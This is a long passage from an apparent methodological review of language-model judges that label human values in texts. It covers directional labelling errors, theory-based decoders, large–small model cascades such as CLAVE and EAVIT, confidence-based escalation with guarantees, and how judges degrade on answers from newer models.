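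In both cases, the two values still add up to 40%. Since both belong to self-transcendence, moving texts from one to the other doesn't change that broad group's share. In the Russian results, for example, self-transcendence made up 18.2% of the models' answers, close to its true share of 20%. But universalism fell from 10% to 5.8%, little more than half its true share, and benevolence rose to about 12.4%.

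Combining values into broad groups doesn't remove every directed error, because some neighbouring values belong to different groups. Power belongs to self-enhancement, for instance, but security, the next value on the circle, belongs to conservation. Four of the ten neighbouring pairs are split this way. In the Russian study, 55.5% of all errors put a text in the wrong broad group. Accuracy was 82.0% for the four groups, compared with 68.3% for single values, but the models still overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

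### Is the direction the same elsewhere?

A second Russian study found the same lean towards openness. For *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (2026), Milkova and Rudnev had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, label posts from the social network VKontakte, and compared its labels with those of three experts on 1,000 posts. GPT-4 chose openness in 9.9% of the cases where most experts saw conservation values, while the reverse happened in 1.8%. For example, experts labelled posts about wanting to be healthy as a concern for safety, while GPT-4 seems to have treated them as self-improvement. A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels made the same error more often, in 16% of the conservation cases.

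Milkova and Rudnev's main results came from using the fine-tuned model to label about 1.1 million posts. Stimulation ranked near the top and security near the bottom, while surveys of Russians show the reverse. They suggest that people may not write most often about the values that matter most to them. That is plausible, but the model's known error would shift the ranking in the same direction, so it could explain some of the mismatch.

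Judges show different biases on other texts. In the twelve Chinese interviews, all four models that Kostina and colleagues tested named security, a conservation value, much more often than the experts did. The models' profiles still looked close to the experts', with a cosine similarity of 0.83 for the best model, where 1 means identical proportions. But this similarity can be high despite a large error on one value. If ten values each have a true share of 10%, and a judge reports 30% for security and divides the rest equally, the similarity is still 0.83.

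The tendency to confuse neighbouring values is also weaker in some tests. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* tested a combination of fine-tuned models on English versions of the sentences from the 2024 ValueEval competition, labelled with nineteen values. The unadjusted results showed no clear link between how often the models confused two values and how far apart those values were on the circle. A small correlation (−0.18) appeared after adjusting for the models' error rate on each value. The ten most strongly confused pairs, which again included stimulation and hedonism, were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 by chance.

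Part of the difference probably comes from the task. Models in the Russian recognition study had to choose one value, so every wrong answer replaced one value with another. A judge that can return any number of values may miss a value without adding another, or find a value in a sentence that has none.

These differences rule out a standard correction for all value judges. A researcher can instead tabulate reference labels against the judge's labels on a sample of the texts under study. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends then reading five to ten texts for each frequent confusion, to see whether the definitions support the reference label or the judge's. If the definitions don't clearly support either label, the researcher should improve them before treating the confusion as the judge's error.

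### Using the circle to choose labels

Since Schwartz's theory says which values go together, it might help a judge choose between doubtful labels. Yeste and Rosso tested this in *Beyond Independent Labels* with their fine-tuned DeBERTa. Instead of applying a threshold to each value separately, their new method, called a decoder, compares whole sets of values and picks the set with the highest score:

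score = sum of margins + bonus for neighbours − penalty for opposites

A value's margin is the log-odds of its probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), minus the log-odds of its threshold. On the circle of nineteen values, each pair within two steps of each other gets a bonus of up to 0.1, and each pair at least eight steps apart gets a penalty of 0.2.

Suppose every threshold is 0.30, and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to power over people and 0.32 to dependability, a form of benevolence. Both pass the threshold, with margins of about 1.25 and 0.09. The two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, so keeping both incurs a penalty of 0.20 and scores 1.25 + 0.09 − 0.20 = 1.14. Power alone scores 1.25, so the decoder drops dependability. If dependability's probability were 0.40, its margin would be 0.44 and the decoder would keep it.

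The decoder made almost no difference to accuracy. F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, which was not statistically significant, and only about 2.5% of sentences received different labels. Yeste and Rosso aimed to make sets of labels more consistent with the theory and chose the decoder's settings to preserve F1, so they did not expect a large gain in accuracy. Their measure of inconsistency fell from 0.563 to 0.548. It stayed at about 0.563 with decoders that used a random order of values or an order based on which labels occur together in the training data.

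The paper concludes that the true order of values matters. But it scores all the decoders against Schwartz's circle, and only one decoder was designed to follow that circle, so that decoder's advantage is partly built into the test. The advantage shows that its labels fit the theory slightly better, which doesn't mean they fit the texts better.

Other ways of using the circle didn't improve accuracy either. Penalising distant errors during training raised F1 to 0.296, but the same penalty with the values in random order around the circle reached 0.295, and neither gain was significant. Giving partial credit to neighbouring values during training reduced F1 to 0.165. With the circle described in its prompt, Qwen2.5 72B had a slightly lower F1, 0.240, and assigned about 40% more values per sentence.

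The circle is poorly suited to correcting the most common confusions. It shows that universalism and benevolence are compatible, but this doesn't help a judge that confuses them determine which of the two a text expresses. The decoder's bonus for neighbouring values may add the wrong one, and the share of false alarms close to a correct value did rise slightly with the decoder, from 19.1% to 19.5%.

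The penalty for opposites may remove correct labels from texts in which values conflict, because it treats opposite values as unlikely to appear together. Values on opposite sides of the circle often appear together when a text weighs one against the other or rejects one for the sake of the other. For example, the reply to the law student contains both self-direction and conformity, because it defends the student's choice against the parents' disapproval.

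## Combining a large model with a small one

Large and small judges tend to fail for different reasons, so combining them can improve accuracy more than using Schwartz's circle, which adds little. A large prompted judge handles unfamiliar wording well, but it may apply the everyday meaning of "power" where the annotators used Schwartz's definition. A small fine-tuned judge has learned how the annotators use each label, but only from a few thousand texts, and it may fail on texts that look different. Together they can be more accurate than either alone if each is used for what it does better.

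### Three designs

Most combinations are cascades, in which the models handle a text one after the other. They differ in which texts reach the second model.

| Design | What happens to a text | Errors the second model can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Both models handle every text, and the second works from the first one's output | Anything missing from that output |
| Gate | The first model decides whether the text expresses any value, and the second labels only the texts that pass | Texts that the gate wrongly rejects |
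| Escalation | The small model labels the texts it is confident about, and the large model labels the rest | The small model's confident mistakes |

A pipeline usually costs the most because the large model reads every text. Gates and escalation save money if most texts never reach the large model.

### How CLAVE works

CLAVE, a pipeline that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, combines a large model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, with a small one, usually Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B. Short statements called value concepts link the two models. Each describes what a response does, in terms general enough to fit many texts. One concept for self-direction is "advocating for personal choice in life-affecting decisions".

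1. GPT-4 reads texts that people have labelled for one value, four at a time, and writes down the features that explain the labels. The texts in a batch resemble each other, which makes a shared feature easier to find. A clustering program then merges concepts that mean nearly the same and keeps the most typical one from each cluster. This produces a pool of concepts for the value.
2. For a new text, GPT-4 first writes concepts from scratch. A program then searches the pool for concepts with a similar meaning. If it finds any with a similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical), these replace the new ones. Otherwise the new concepts stay.
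3. The small model, fine-tuned on the labelled texts and their concepts, receives the value's definition and the concepts for the new text. It returns "adheres", "opposes" or "unrelated", whichever it gives the highest probability.

GPT-4 might describe the first sentence of the reply to the law student as "telling a student to make their own career decision", and the program would probably replace this with the self-direction concept above. Conformity needs two concepts, one for dismissing the parents' disapproval and one for sparing them hurt. If GPT-4 writes only the second, the small model will probably output "adheres". It may be unable to detect the omission, because the published prompt contains only the definition and the concepts, although the equations in the paper also give it the text.

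This helps because very different texts can share a concept. Advice on breaking into a house shares few words with advice on holding a hostage, but "providing steps to commit illegal activities" describes both. A small model that has learned to judge this concept doesn't need to have seen a text about hostages to judge one.

If the similarity threshold is low, the program swaps in concepts that don't fit the text, but if it is high, the small model more often has to judge concepts that weren't in its training data. As Yao and colleagues raised the threshold, accuracy first rose and then fell. Accuracy was also clearly lower on texts that kept their new concepts than on texts matched to the pool, so CLAVE still depends on how well its training examples cover the texts it labels.

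### What ValEval contains

Yao and colleagues tested CLAVE on ValEval, which covers Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations and 14 categories of social risk, such as hate speech and privacy violation. Three annotators with a background in psychology or a related field labelled each pairing of a text with a value, and the majority label was final. For Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, the annotators chose between "adheres", "opposes" and "unrelated". For social risks, they recorded only whether the response carries the risk. Average agreement between annotators was 87.7% for social risks, 85.0% for Schwartz's values and 72.6% for moral foundations.

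Each value system has a training set, with up to 100 examples for each label of each value, and three test sets, or splits:

- The **original** split comes from the same source as the training set. For Schwartz's values, this is FULCRA, with its provocative questions and model responses.
- The **perturbed** split contains rewritten texts from the original test set. Some rewrites only change the wording, so the label stays the same. Others change the few words that matter, so that the label flips. Another language model, Mistral Large, wrote these versions, and people removed the poor ones.
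- The **generalised** split comes from a different dataset. For Schwartz's values, this is Do-Not-Answer, which researchers built to test models' safeguards. For moral foundations, it is Moral Stories, in which a character follows or breaks a social norm.

The table shows the percentage of correct labels for Schwartz's values, on 1,000 original, 603 perturbed and 406 generalised examples.

| Judge | Original | Perturbed | Generalised |
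|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 53.79 | 68.13 | 71.62 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 76.29 | 70.89 | 76.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 77.97 | 70.56 | 83.31 |
| CLAVE with Llama 2 | 69.85 | 82.12 | 83.71 |
| CLAVE with Mistral | 75.26 | 75.05 | 82.45 |
| Three crowd workers combined | 60.21 | 68.65 | 88.91 |

### Is CLAVE an optimal balance?

Yao and colleagues conclude that CLAVE is "an optimal balance" because it adapts to the annotators' labels and still works on new texts. The comparison with fine-tuned Mistral partly supports this. CLAVE does no better than Mistral on the original split, but it leads by 4.2 points on the perturbed split and 6.3 on the generalised one. It also needs fewer labelled examples, since its lead over fine-tuned Llama 2 was larger with 10 or 20 training examples per label than with 100.

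The three splits differ in difficulty, so changes in accuracy between them are weak evidence about robustness. The plain prompt involves no training on ValEval, yet its accuracy rises from 54% to 72% as the texts become less similar to the training set, and the crowd workers improve even more. The shifted texts must be easier or have a different mix of labels.

Another result suggests that the mix of labels affects the scores. ChatEval, in which several prompted models discuss each text, got 16.46% right on the original split and 81.42% on the perturbed one. Random guessing among three labels would get 33%. A judge that nearly always returns the same label could produce both figures if that label is rare in the original split and common in the perturbed one. The labels in the generalised split may also be uneven, since all the published examples from it are responses that reject a harmful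 request or a prejudiced claim. If most of the other responses do the same, a judge that always answers "adheres" will score well.

It is fairer to compare each judge with the plain prompt on the same split. Fine-tuned Mistral leads the prompt by 22.5 points on the original split, 2.8 on the perturbed one and 4.6 on the generalised one. CLAVE with Mistral leads by 21.5, 6.9 and 10.8. CLAVE's lead also shrinks by about half or more on the shifted texts, but by less than the lead of fine-tuned Mistral alone.

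"Optimal" is also too strong because a single larger model did about as well on Schwartz's values. Averaged over the three splits, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo got 77.3% right and CLAVE with Mistral got 77.6%. CLAVE was cheaper, at an estimated $50 for one value system compared with $90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the generalised texts about social risks, CLAVE got 88.65% right and fine-tuned Mistral only 53.51%. But the plain prompt got 89.60%, so a researcher interested only in those risks would not have needed the small model.

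The results for moral foundations are much worse.

| Judge | Original | Perturbed | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 39.01 | 54.19 | 25.26 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 67.56 | 46.98 | 29.01 |
| CLAVE with Mistral | 67.56 | 51.25 | 35.25 |
| Kaleido | 22.71 | 26.67 | 64.75 |
| Three crowd workers combined | 85.75 | 82.66 | 49.25 |

On the generalised split, CLAVE is barely better than random guessing. Kaleido, an older model trained to find values, rights and duties in everyday situations, got nearly twice as many labels right. Kaleido did very badly on the other two splits, so it may suit short stories about norms particularly well, or it may favour a label that is common in this split. The crowd workers' drop from 83% to 49% suggests that the reference labels are also part of the problem. Yao and colleagues had to assign each story's norm to the foundation that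 fitted it best, and many norms plausibly fit more than one. This split is therefore poor evidence of how far CLAVE falls short, but it contradicts the claim that CLAVE is best or close to best on every split.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The case for adding a small model rests on the large one's 54% on the original Schwartz texts, and a current model would probably do better. It might not do much better without examples, though, because crowd workers reached only 60% even with the annotators' guidelines. Some labels seem to depend on conventions not stated in the guidelines, which a judge has to learn from labelled texts. Researchers have since used CLAVE on answers from newer models, and others have tested different ways of combining judges.

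### Narrowing the list of values

In Zhu and colleagues' method EAVIT, a small model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, first settles the clear values, and GPT-4o then decides the doubtful ones. EAVIT escalates individual values, so GPT-4o may receive a text because of one doubtful value when the small model has already settled the other 19.

The small model labels each text five times, with some randomness in its output. Values it assigns all five times count as present, and values it never assigns count as absent. GPT-4o receives the text and the definitions of the values assigned one to four times. On the arguments from the 2023 ValueEval competition, this left GPT-4o with an average of 3.3 of the 20 values per argument.

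Running the small model several times makes it less likely to miss a value. Suppose a text expresses humility, but the model names it in only 30% of runs. A single run would miss it 70% of the time, while five independent runs would all miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so GPT-4o would get to check it in the other 83% of cases. Repeated runs also give GPT-4o more wrong candidates to reject. A value that the small model wrongly names in 5% of runs would make the list for 23% of texts. Extra runs don't help if the small model never learned to recognise a value, because GPT-4o can't add values to the list.

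Zhu and colleagues' combination, EAVIT, had a much higher F1 (0.69) than either model alone. Combining the two models could not have helped this much if they had made the same mistakes. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, F1 was still 0.66. EAVIT also sends the large model only about 450 tokens per text, less than a fifth of what a prompt with all the definitions takes. This count excludes the five runs of the small model on the researchers' own hardware.

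EAVIT had a smaller advantage on ValueNet, the dataset of short behaviour descriptions. When GPT-4o mini judged one value at a time, it and EAVIT both got 78% of the test labels right, and EAVIT's only advantage was that it used fewer tokens.

In a further test, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the survey answers of 20 real people and had it write opinions on 20 topics as each of them. The values that EAVIT found in these texts matched the survey answers with an average accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a single prompt. But a model playing someone with given values probably expresses them more plainly than it expresses values in its ordinary answers, so this is weak evidence about how reliable value profiles of models are.

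### Presence gates

Many texts express no value at all, so it seems wasteful to run a detailed judge on all of them. A gate removes these texts first, but it also removes some that do express a value, and the next model never sees them. If a gate has a recall of 0.8 and the classifier behind it has a recall of 0.7 on the texts that pass, together they find

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

or 56% of the true cases. The loss is smaller if both models tend to miss the same texts. If the classifier would have missed every text that the gate rejects, the gate costs nothing and recall stays at 70%.

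A gate also removes false positives, so it can be worth having even if recall drops. Suppose a value is present in 100 of 1,000 texts. Without a gate, the classifier finds 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 other texts. Suppose a gate lets through 80% of the texts with the value and 40% of those without it. If the two models' errors are independent, 56 correct flags and 18 wrong ones remain. F1 hardly changes, from 0.65 to 0.64, but the value's reported share falls from 11.5% to 7.4%. The true share is 10%, so the gate makes the value profile less accurate in this example.

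*Human Values in a Single Sentence* tested gates on the news and manifesto sentences from the 2024 competition. A fine-tuned DeBERTa first decided whether a sentence expresses any of the nineteen values. Its F1 was about 0.73, which the paper presents as good evidence that a model can learn to detect whether a value is present. But about half of the sentences express a value, so a gate that passed every sentence would have an F1 of 0.67.

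The value classifier reached an F1 of 0.302 with the gate in front and 0.316 without it, using the same added features. The gate worked best when it rejected little, letting through any sentence with at least a 0.10 probability of expressing a value. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the gate's effect, because the researchers trained the classifier behind it only on sentences that express a value. That classifier had therefore seen no examples of the sentences without values that the gate sometimes let through.

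Lowering the threshold for the value labels from 0.50 to 0.30 helped more than any gate. It raised the F1 of a plain DeBERTa from 0.282 to 0.315 and took almost no extra compute. The best English-only entry in the 2024 competition was a cascade with an F1 of about 0.28, so a single model with the lower threshold would have beaten it.

The gate did slightly improve one prompted judge. Gemma 2 9B, with 20 labelled examples in its prompt, rose from 0.233 to 0.238, still far below DeBERTa. Prompted judges often assign too many values, and a gate can remove some of the extra ones without retraining the judge.

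Adding another gate lowers recall further. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tried designs that first look for any value, then for a broad group such as openness to change, and only then for the values in that group. If each gate has a recall of 0.8 and the final classifier has 0.7, about 45% of the true cases remain. In their tests, gates based on broad groups did not reliably improve the final labels.

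Voting worked better than gates. When Yeste and Rosso averaged the probabilities from several fine-tuned models, F1 for one group of values rose from 0.286 to 0.303. Small prompted models did poorly alone but sometimes improved a vote, probably because they made different mistakes from the fine-tuned ones. In a vote, both models classify every text, so one model's output can still correct the other's mistake.

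### When escalation pays

In an escalation design, overall accuracy depends on the share of texts that the small judge keeps (k) and on how accurate each judge is on the texts it handles:

overall accuracy = k × small judge's accuracy on kept texts + (1 − k) × large judge's accuracy on the rest

Suppose the small judge keeps 70% of the texts and labels 90% of those correctly. If the large judge is 75% accurate on the rest, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 85.5%. If it is only 54% accurate on them, overall accuracy is 79.2%.

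A researcher therefore needs to know the large judge's accuracy on the escalated texts, which will usually be lower than its overall accuracy because these texts were difficult for the small judge. If the small judge would have got 60% of them right, sending them to a large judge with 54% accuracy reduces the total from 81% to 79.2% and costs more. This could happen in practice, since on ValEval's original Schwartz texts the plain prompt got 54% right overall and fine-tuned Mistral got 76%. Yao and colleagues point out that most routing designs assume the larger model is the better judge, which isn't always true for values.

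Escalation also needs a good measure of confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that language-model judges tend to be more confident than their accuracy justifies. A small judge with a confidence of 0.95 on most texts will escalate almost none of them, even though it gets many wrong.

### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed an escalation method that guarantees a minimum level of agreement with people under certain conditions. They tested it on predicting which of two summaries or chatbot answers people prefer, so their results are only indirect evidence about value labels.

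**Estimating confidence.** The researchers prompt the judge several times, usually five. Each prompt contains a few examples labelled by a different human annotator, so the judge imitates a different annotator each time. Its confidence is the average probability of the winning label, so one dissenting imitation can lower it noticeably. If five imitations give "present" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the label is "present" and the confidence is 0.72. With GPT-4 on one dataset, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 10.

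To set the confidence threshold, the researchers have people label a calibration set, typically of 500 texts. They start with a very strict threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the texts above it. From this count, they calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the upper limit exceeds the error rate they will accept.

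Using the upper limit of the error rate makes a threshold less likely to pass because of a lucky sample. Suppose a researcher accepts 10% errors. If the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 texts above the threshold, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 8% (at 90% confidence), so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on one of 20, the observed rate is still 5%, but the upper limit is about 18%, so the threshold fails.

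In escalation, the cheapest judge labels every text on which its confidence reaches a set threshold. The rest go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and so on. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the text gets no label.

The guarantee has this form:

P(judge's label = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold, α is the accepted error rate and the human label is the annotators' majority choice. The statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, a researcher who repeated the procedure with many new calibration sets would get at least 85% agreement on the labelled texts in at least 90% of the repetitions.

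On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the comparisons. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade labelled 63.2% of the comparisons and reached the target in 91.0% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the labels, and Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the rest.

The cascade's cost depends on the settings. With a target of 80% and a single imitation per judge, the cascade cost about a fifth as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With five imitations and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much.

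### What the guarantee leaves open for values

The guarantee assumes that the calibration texts are a random sample from the same source as the texts that the judges will label. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still reached its target in more than 90% of runs, though it labelled slightly fewer comparisons. Both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations, so the difference between them was fairly mild.

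The guarantee also covers only the texts that receive a label, which is a problem for value profiles. In the chatbot data, human annotators agreed with each other less often on the comparisons the judges left unlabelled (81.5%, against 90.2% on the rest). If the same is true of values, a profile will leave out many of the ambiguous texts. Suppose self-direction is present in 30% of the 600 answers the judges label and in 60% of the 400 they don't. The profile would show 30%, although the true figure is 42%.

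For rare values, a judge can meet the target by always answering "absent". A researcher can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for "present" labels. But if 5% of texts express a value, 500 random calibration texts would contain only about 25 true cases.

Confidence is harder to use when a judge chooses among many labels. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) studies judges that pick the best of several responses. With more than two candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably goes with fewer disagreements, so a single confidence threshold stops working. The paper proposes finding a shortlist that very probably contains the human choice, then either choosing from it or giving no answer. A judge that names the strongest of ten values might face the same problem. A shortlist would suit it well, since the correct value was usually among the models' top three in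 the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues.

A retest with newer judges gave mixed results. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) ran cascades that ended with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from 2025, and replaced the imitated annotators with a trained confidence estimator. One cascade met the same 85% target in 94.8% and 92.7% of runs on two datasets, but in only 79.2% and 51.6% on the other two, below the guaranteed 90%. Part of the shortfall may come from measuring agreement on a limited number of test texts, but a researcher would be wise to check a cascade on a second human-labelled sample before relying on its guarantee.

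When a text remains doubtful, the judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which concerns factual answers, searches the web and then passes the text to a person if the search doesn't resolve the doubt. A web search would rarely show which value a text expresses, but retrieving the relevant part of the annotation guide might, since short definitions and rules helped some of the judges that Yeste and Rosso tested earlier.

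### Disagreement as a signal

A system can also escalate when judges disagree, which requires no confidence score. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) used two open models to check whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and used a third model only when the two disagreed. On one set of questions, the three judges individually had kappas of 0.84 to 0.89 with the human majority, and the combination reached 0.91. A value judge is likely to score far lower, because labelling values is much harder than matching an answer to a reference.

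Sending disagreements to a third judge works only if the first two judges make different mistakes. If each is right on 80% of yes-or-no labels and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of texts and are both wrong on only 4%. If they always make the same errors, they never disagree, so no texts go to the third judge.

Another option is to choose the judges separately for each text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a program to predict which of ten models would agree with human experts about a text, based on features such as its length, complexity and topic. The models predicted to be most reliable then scored the text, with their scores weighted by predicted reliability. On summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, the combined scores agreed with people better than those of any fixed panel. The method worked best with five to eight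 judges per text, so it improves accuracy without saving money.

The most recent evidence suggests that shared errors limit all of these methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined a cheap specialised judge with large language models as a fallback. On 406 pairs from a medical test, this cascade got 331 right, only eight more than the 323 Gemini got right alone, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. With thresholds set on separate data, accuracy was 80.0% for the cascade and 78.5% for the best single judge. On the tests that used graded ratings, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When a cheap judge is confidently wrong about a text, a large judge would therefore often get it wrong too, and escalating the text would not have helped.

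## Judging answers from models the judge has not seen

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds only if new texts come from the same source as the calibration texts, and a similar limit applies to every accuracy figure for a value judge. Researchers who profile language models usually exceed this limit because new models appear every few months, so a judge often labels answers from models that did not exist when people last checked its labels. Any difference between the texts used to train or check a judge and the texts it labels later is called a distribution shift.

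### What can change

The questions, the source model and the prevalence of each value can all change, and each change harms a judge in its own way.

Many of FULCRA's questions are provocative, like the one about the price of a hitman. A judge trained on the answers may learn to label any refusal as adhering to conformity and security. It would then produce false positives on ordinary questions. For example, a model that declines to tell a student whether to leave a law degree isn't upholding either value.

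A new source model can cause errors even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a judge reads answers sentence by sentence and has a 2% chance of wrongly finding the value "security" in each sentence. If these errors are independent, the judge wrongly flags about 10% of five-sentence answers and about 20% of eleven-sentence answers (1 − 0.98¹¹) when none of them involve security. A model that writes longer answers then looks more concerned with security. A more capable model may also weigh values against each other more often, which makes its answers harder to label.

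False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when a value is rare, so a change in prevalence affects how much a researcher can trust each flag. It also affects fine-tuned judges in another way, because their probabilities partly reflect how common each value was in training. Suppose a value appeared in 20% of the training texts, and the judge gives a new text a probability of 50%. The text's wording has raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. If half of the new model's answers express the value, the same wording should give odds of 4:1, or 80%. The judge therefore misses cases that a threshold adjusted for the new prevalence would catch.

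A researcher can separate these effects by having people label a new model's answers to old questions, which show the effect of the source model, and an old model's answers to new questions, which show the effect of the questions. ValEval's generalised split can't separate them because it comes from a different dataset. Comparing sensitivity and specificity also helps, because kappa and F1 depend on prevalence too. But a value profile is meant to measure prevalence, so a researcher can't avoid shifts in prevalence when models really differ.

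### The shelf life of a fine-tuned judge

The most careful test of how judges handle answers from a different model comes from outside value research. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones, and vice versa. They used competition-style mathematics problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions from fields such as law, psychology and physics. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the strong ones, which were mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

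The judge receives a question and two answers from the same source model, one correct and one incorrect, and has to pick the better one. It sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scores a point only if it picks the correct answer both times, so random guessing would get 25%. The researchers fine-tuned three open models in three ways: to imitate correct verdicts written by GPT-4o, to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, or both. The weak and strong sets used the same questions.

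Singh and colleagues define these measures, among others:

- FutureProof = the weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − its accuracy on weak answers
- RefreshAdvantage = the strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − the weak-trained judge's accuracy on them
- BackCompatibility = the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak answers − the weak-trained judge's accuracy on them

For example, Mistral Small 24B, trained in both ways on weak mathematics answers, judged 71.4% of weak answers and 65.2% of strong ones correctly, a FutureProof score of −6.2 points. Training it on strong answers instead raised its accuracy on strong answers to 71.1%, a RefreshAdvantage of +5.9 points, and lowered its accuracy on weak answers to 68.5%, a BackCompatibility of −2.9 points.

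The table gives the range across all the trained judges, in percentage points, on questions that were not in their training data.

| Measure | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on weaker models' answers struggle with answers from stronger models. The FutureProof scores alone don't establish this, because strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot. Before fine-tuning, the three models already did 3.5 points worse on average on stronger models' mathematics answers. After training on weaker models' answers, the average drop was nearly the same, at 3.6 points.

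RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. In mathematics, judges trained on strong answers scored 4.1 points higher on average than judges trained on weak answers when both judged strong answers. On weak answers they did about one point worse, although they should have done better there too if strong answers were simply better training material. So it seems to matter whether the training answers resemble the ones being judged. On the knowledge questions, the strong-trained judges were slightly better on weak answers too, so part of their advantage may well come from strong answers being better training material.

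New questions lowered the judges' accuracy at least as much as new models did. In mathematics, the trained judges were on average 4.9 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from training, and 10 points less accurate in the worst case. The untrained versions were about equally accurate on both sets of questions, so the gap must come from training.

Some further training on strong answers did not reliably fix judges that had been trained on weak ones. After this training, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.9% to 37.2% on strong answers to new questions. One based on Ministral 8B stayed at about 55%, while a version trained on strong answers from the start reached 59%.

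### What carries over to values

The sizes of these effects are probably different for value judges. To judge a mathematical argument, a model has to find the mistake in it, which gets harder as the arguments get better. Labeling values doesn't require solving a problem. A stronger model's advice to the law student could be harder to label than a weaker model's because it is more balanced, or easier because it is clearer.

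A judge's performance may also drop less on new questions when it classifies values than when it grades mathematics. It can memorise the answer to a mathematics problem, but no single label is correct for every reply to the law student. It could still learn which labels usually go with a question, and then give too little weight to the reply.

In other ways, the test was easier than labelling values. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so its habits of style appeared in both and largely cancelled out. A value judge reads one answer at a time, so they can't cancel out. Exactly one answer in every pair was correct, so prevalence was always 50%. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure whether errors went mostly in one direction, which is what distorts a value profile.

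The general finding that a judge fits the answers it was trained on does carry over to judging values, as does a way to test for it. The test would involve training one judge on older models' answers and another on newer models' answers to the same questions, then comparing both with fresh human labels.

### Moral classifiers on another website

*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) ran a similar test on moral foundations, using tweets and Reddit comments written by people instead of texts by two generations of models. It fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, two small, older language models, on texts from one site and tested them on texts from the other.

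For authority, classifiers transferred poorly in both directions, and much worse from Twitter to Reddit. A DistilBERT trained on Reddit found 21% of the tweets that annotators had marked for authority, while the classifiers trained on Twitter found only 1% to 2% of the Reddit comments marked for it. If 100 of 1,000 comments express authority, such a classifier finds one or two, and a researcher might conclude that Reddit users hardly care about authority. Precision fell only slightly, so reading the flagged comments would not have revealed the problem. To find it, someone has to label comments that the classifier did not flag.

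Some of the loss may come from differences in labelling rather than in the texts. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which introduced the Reddit data and called its early transfer results encouraging, notes that the Reddit and Twitter texts come from different periods. Its annotators also split fairness into equality and proportionality, while the Twitter annotators used a single label. When the labelling rules change along with the texts, a classifier can lose accuracy even if the new texts are no harder for it to classify. Researchers who move a value judge to a new source model can avoid this problem by having the same people label old and new answers under the same guide.

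### How researchers check judges on newer models

People often check a judge on output from different models than the ones a study compares. The Value Compass platform uses a CLAVE recogniser to score 33 models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The published CLAVE training texts for Schwartz's values come from FULCRA, which is older than both models.

Yao and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for the platform, but none of it compares the recogniser's labels with human labels. Two older models got implausibly high scores on moral questionnaires and lower scores on open-ended prompts. Four newer models gave similar results on a fixed set of questions but different results on the platform's own questions. In a case study, o3-mini recommended creative, hands-on teaching and DeepSeek-R1 recommended standardised lessons, consistent with their scores on self-direction and conformity.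 Fifteen people also rated the platform's usefulness.

The differences between the four newer models are also weaker evidence than they look. The platform writes new questions as models are released, and it favours questions on which the recogniser's labels differ between models. Some of those differences may be the recogniser's errors. If the recogniser misreads one model's style on a certain kind of question, such questions will appear especially informative, and the platform will favour more of them.

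*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* reports a proper human check, but on a narrow range of source models. The study compares the values that a model says it would encourage with the values in its actual advice. Two annotators labelled 240 texts from GPT-4o and reached a kappa of 0.81 for presence and stance together. (For presence alone, the paper gives 0.75 in its main text and 0.81 in its appendix.)

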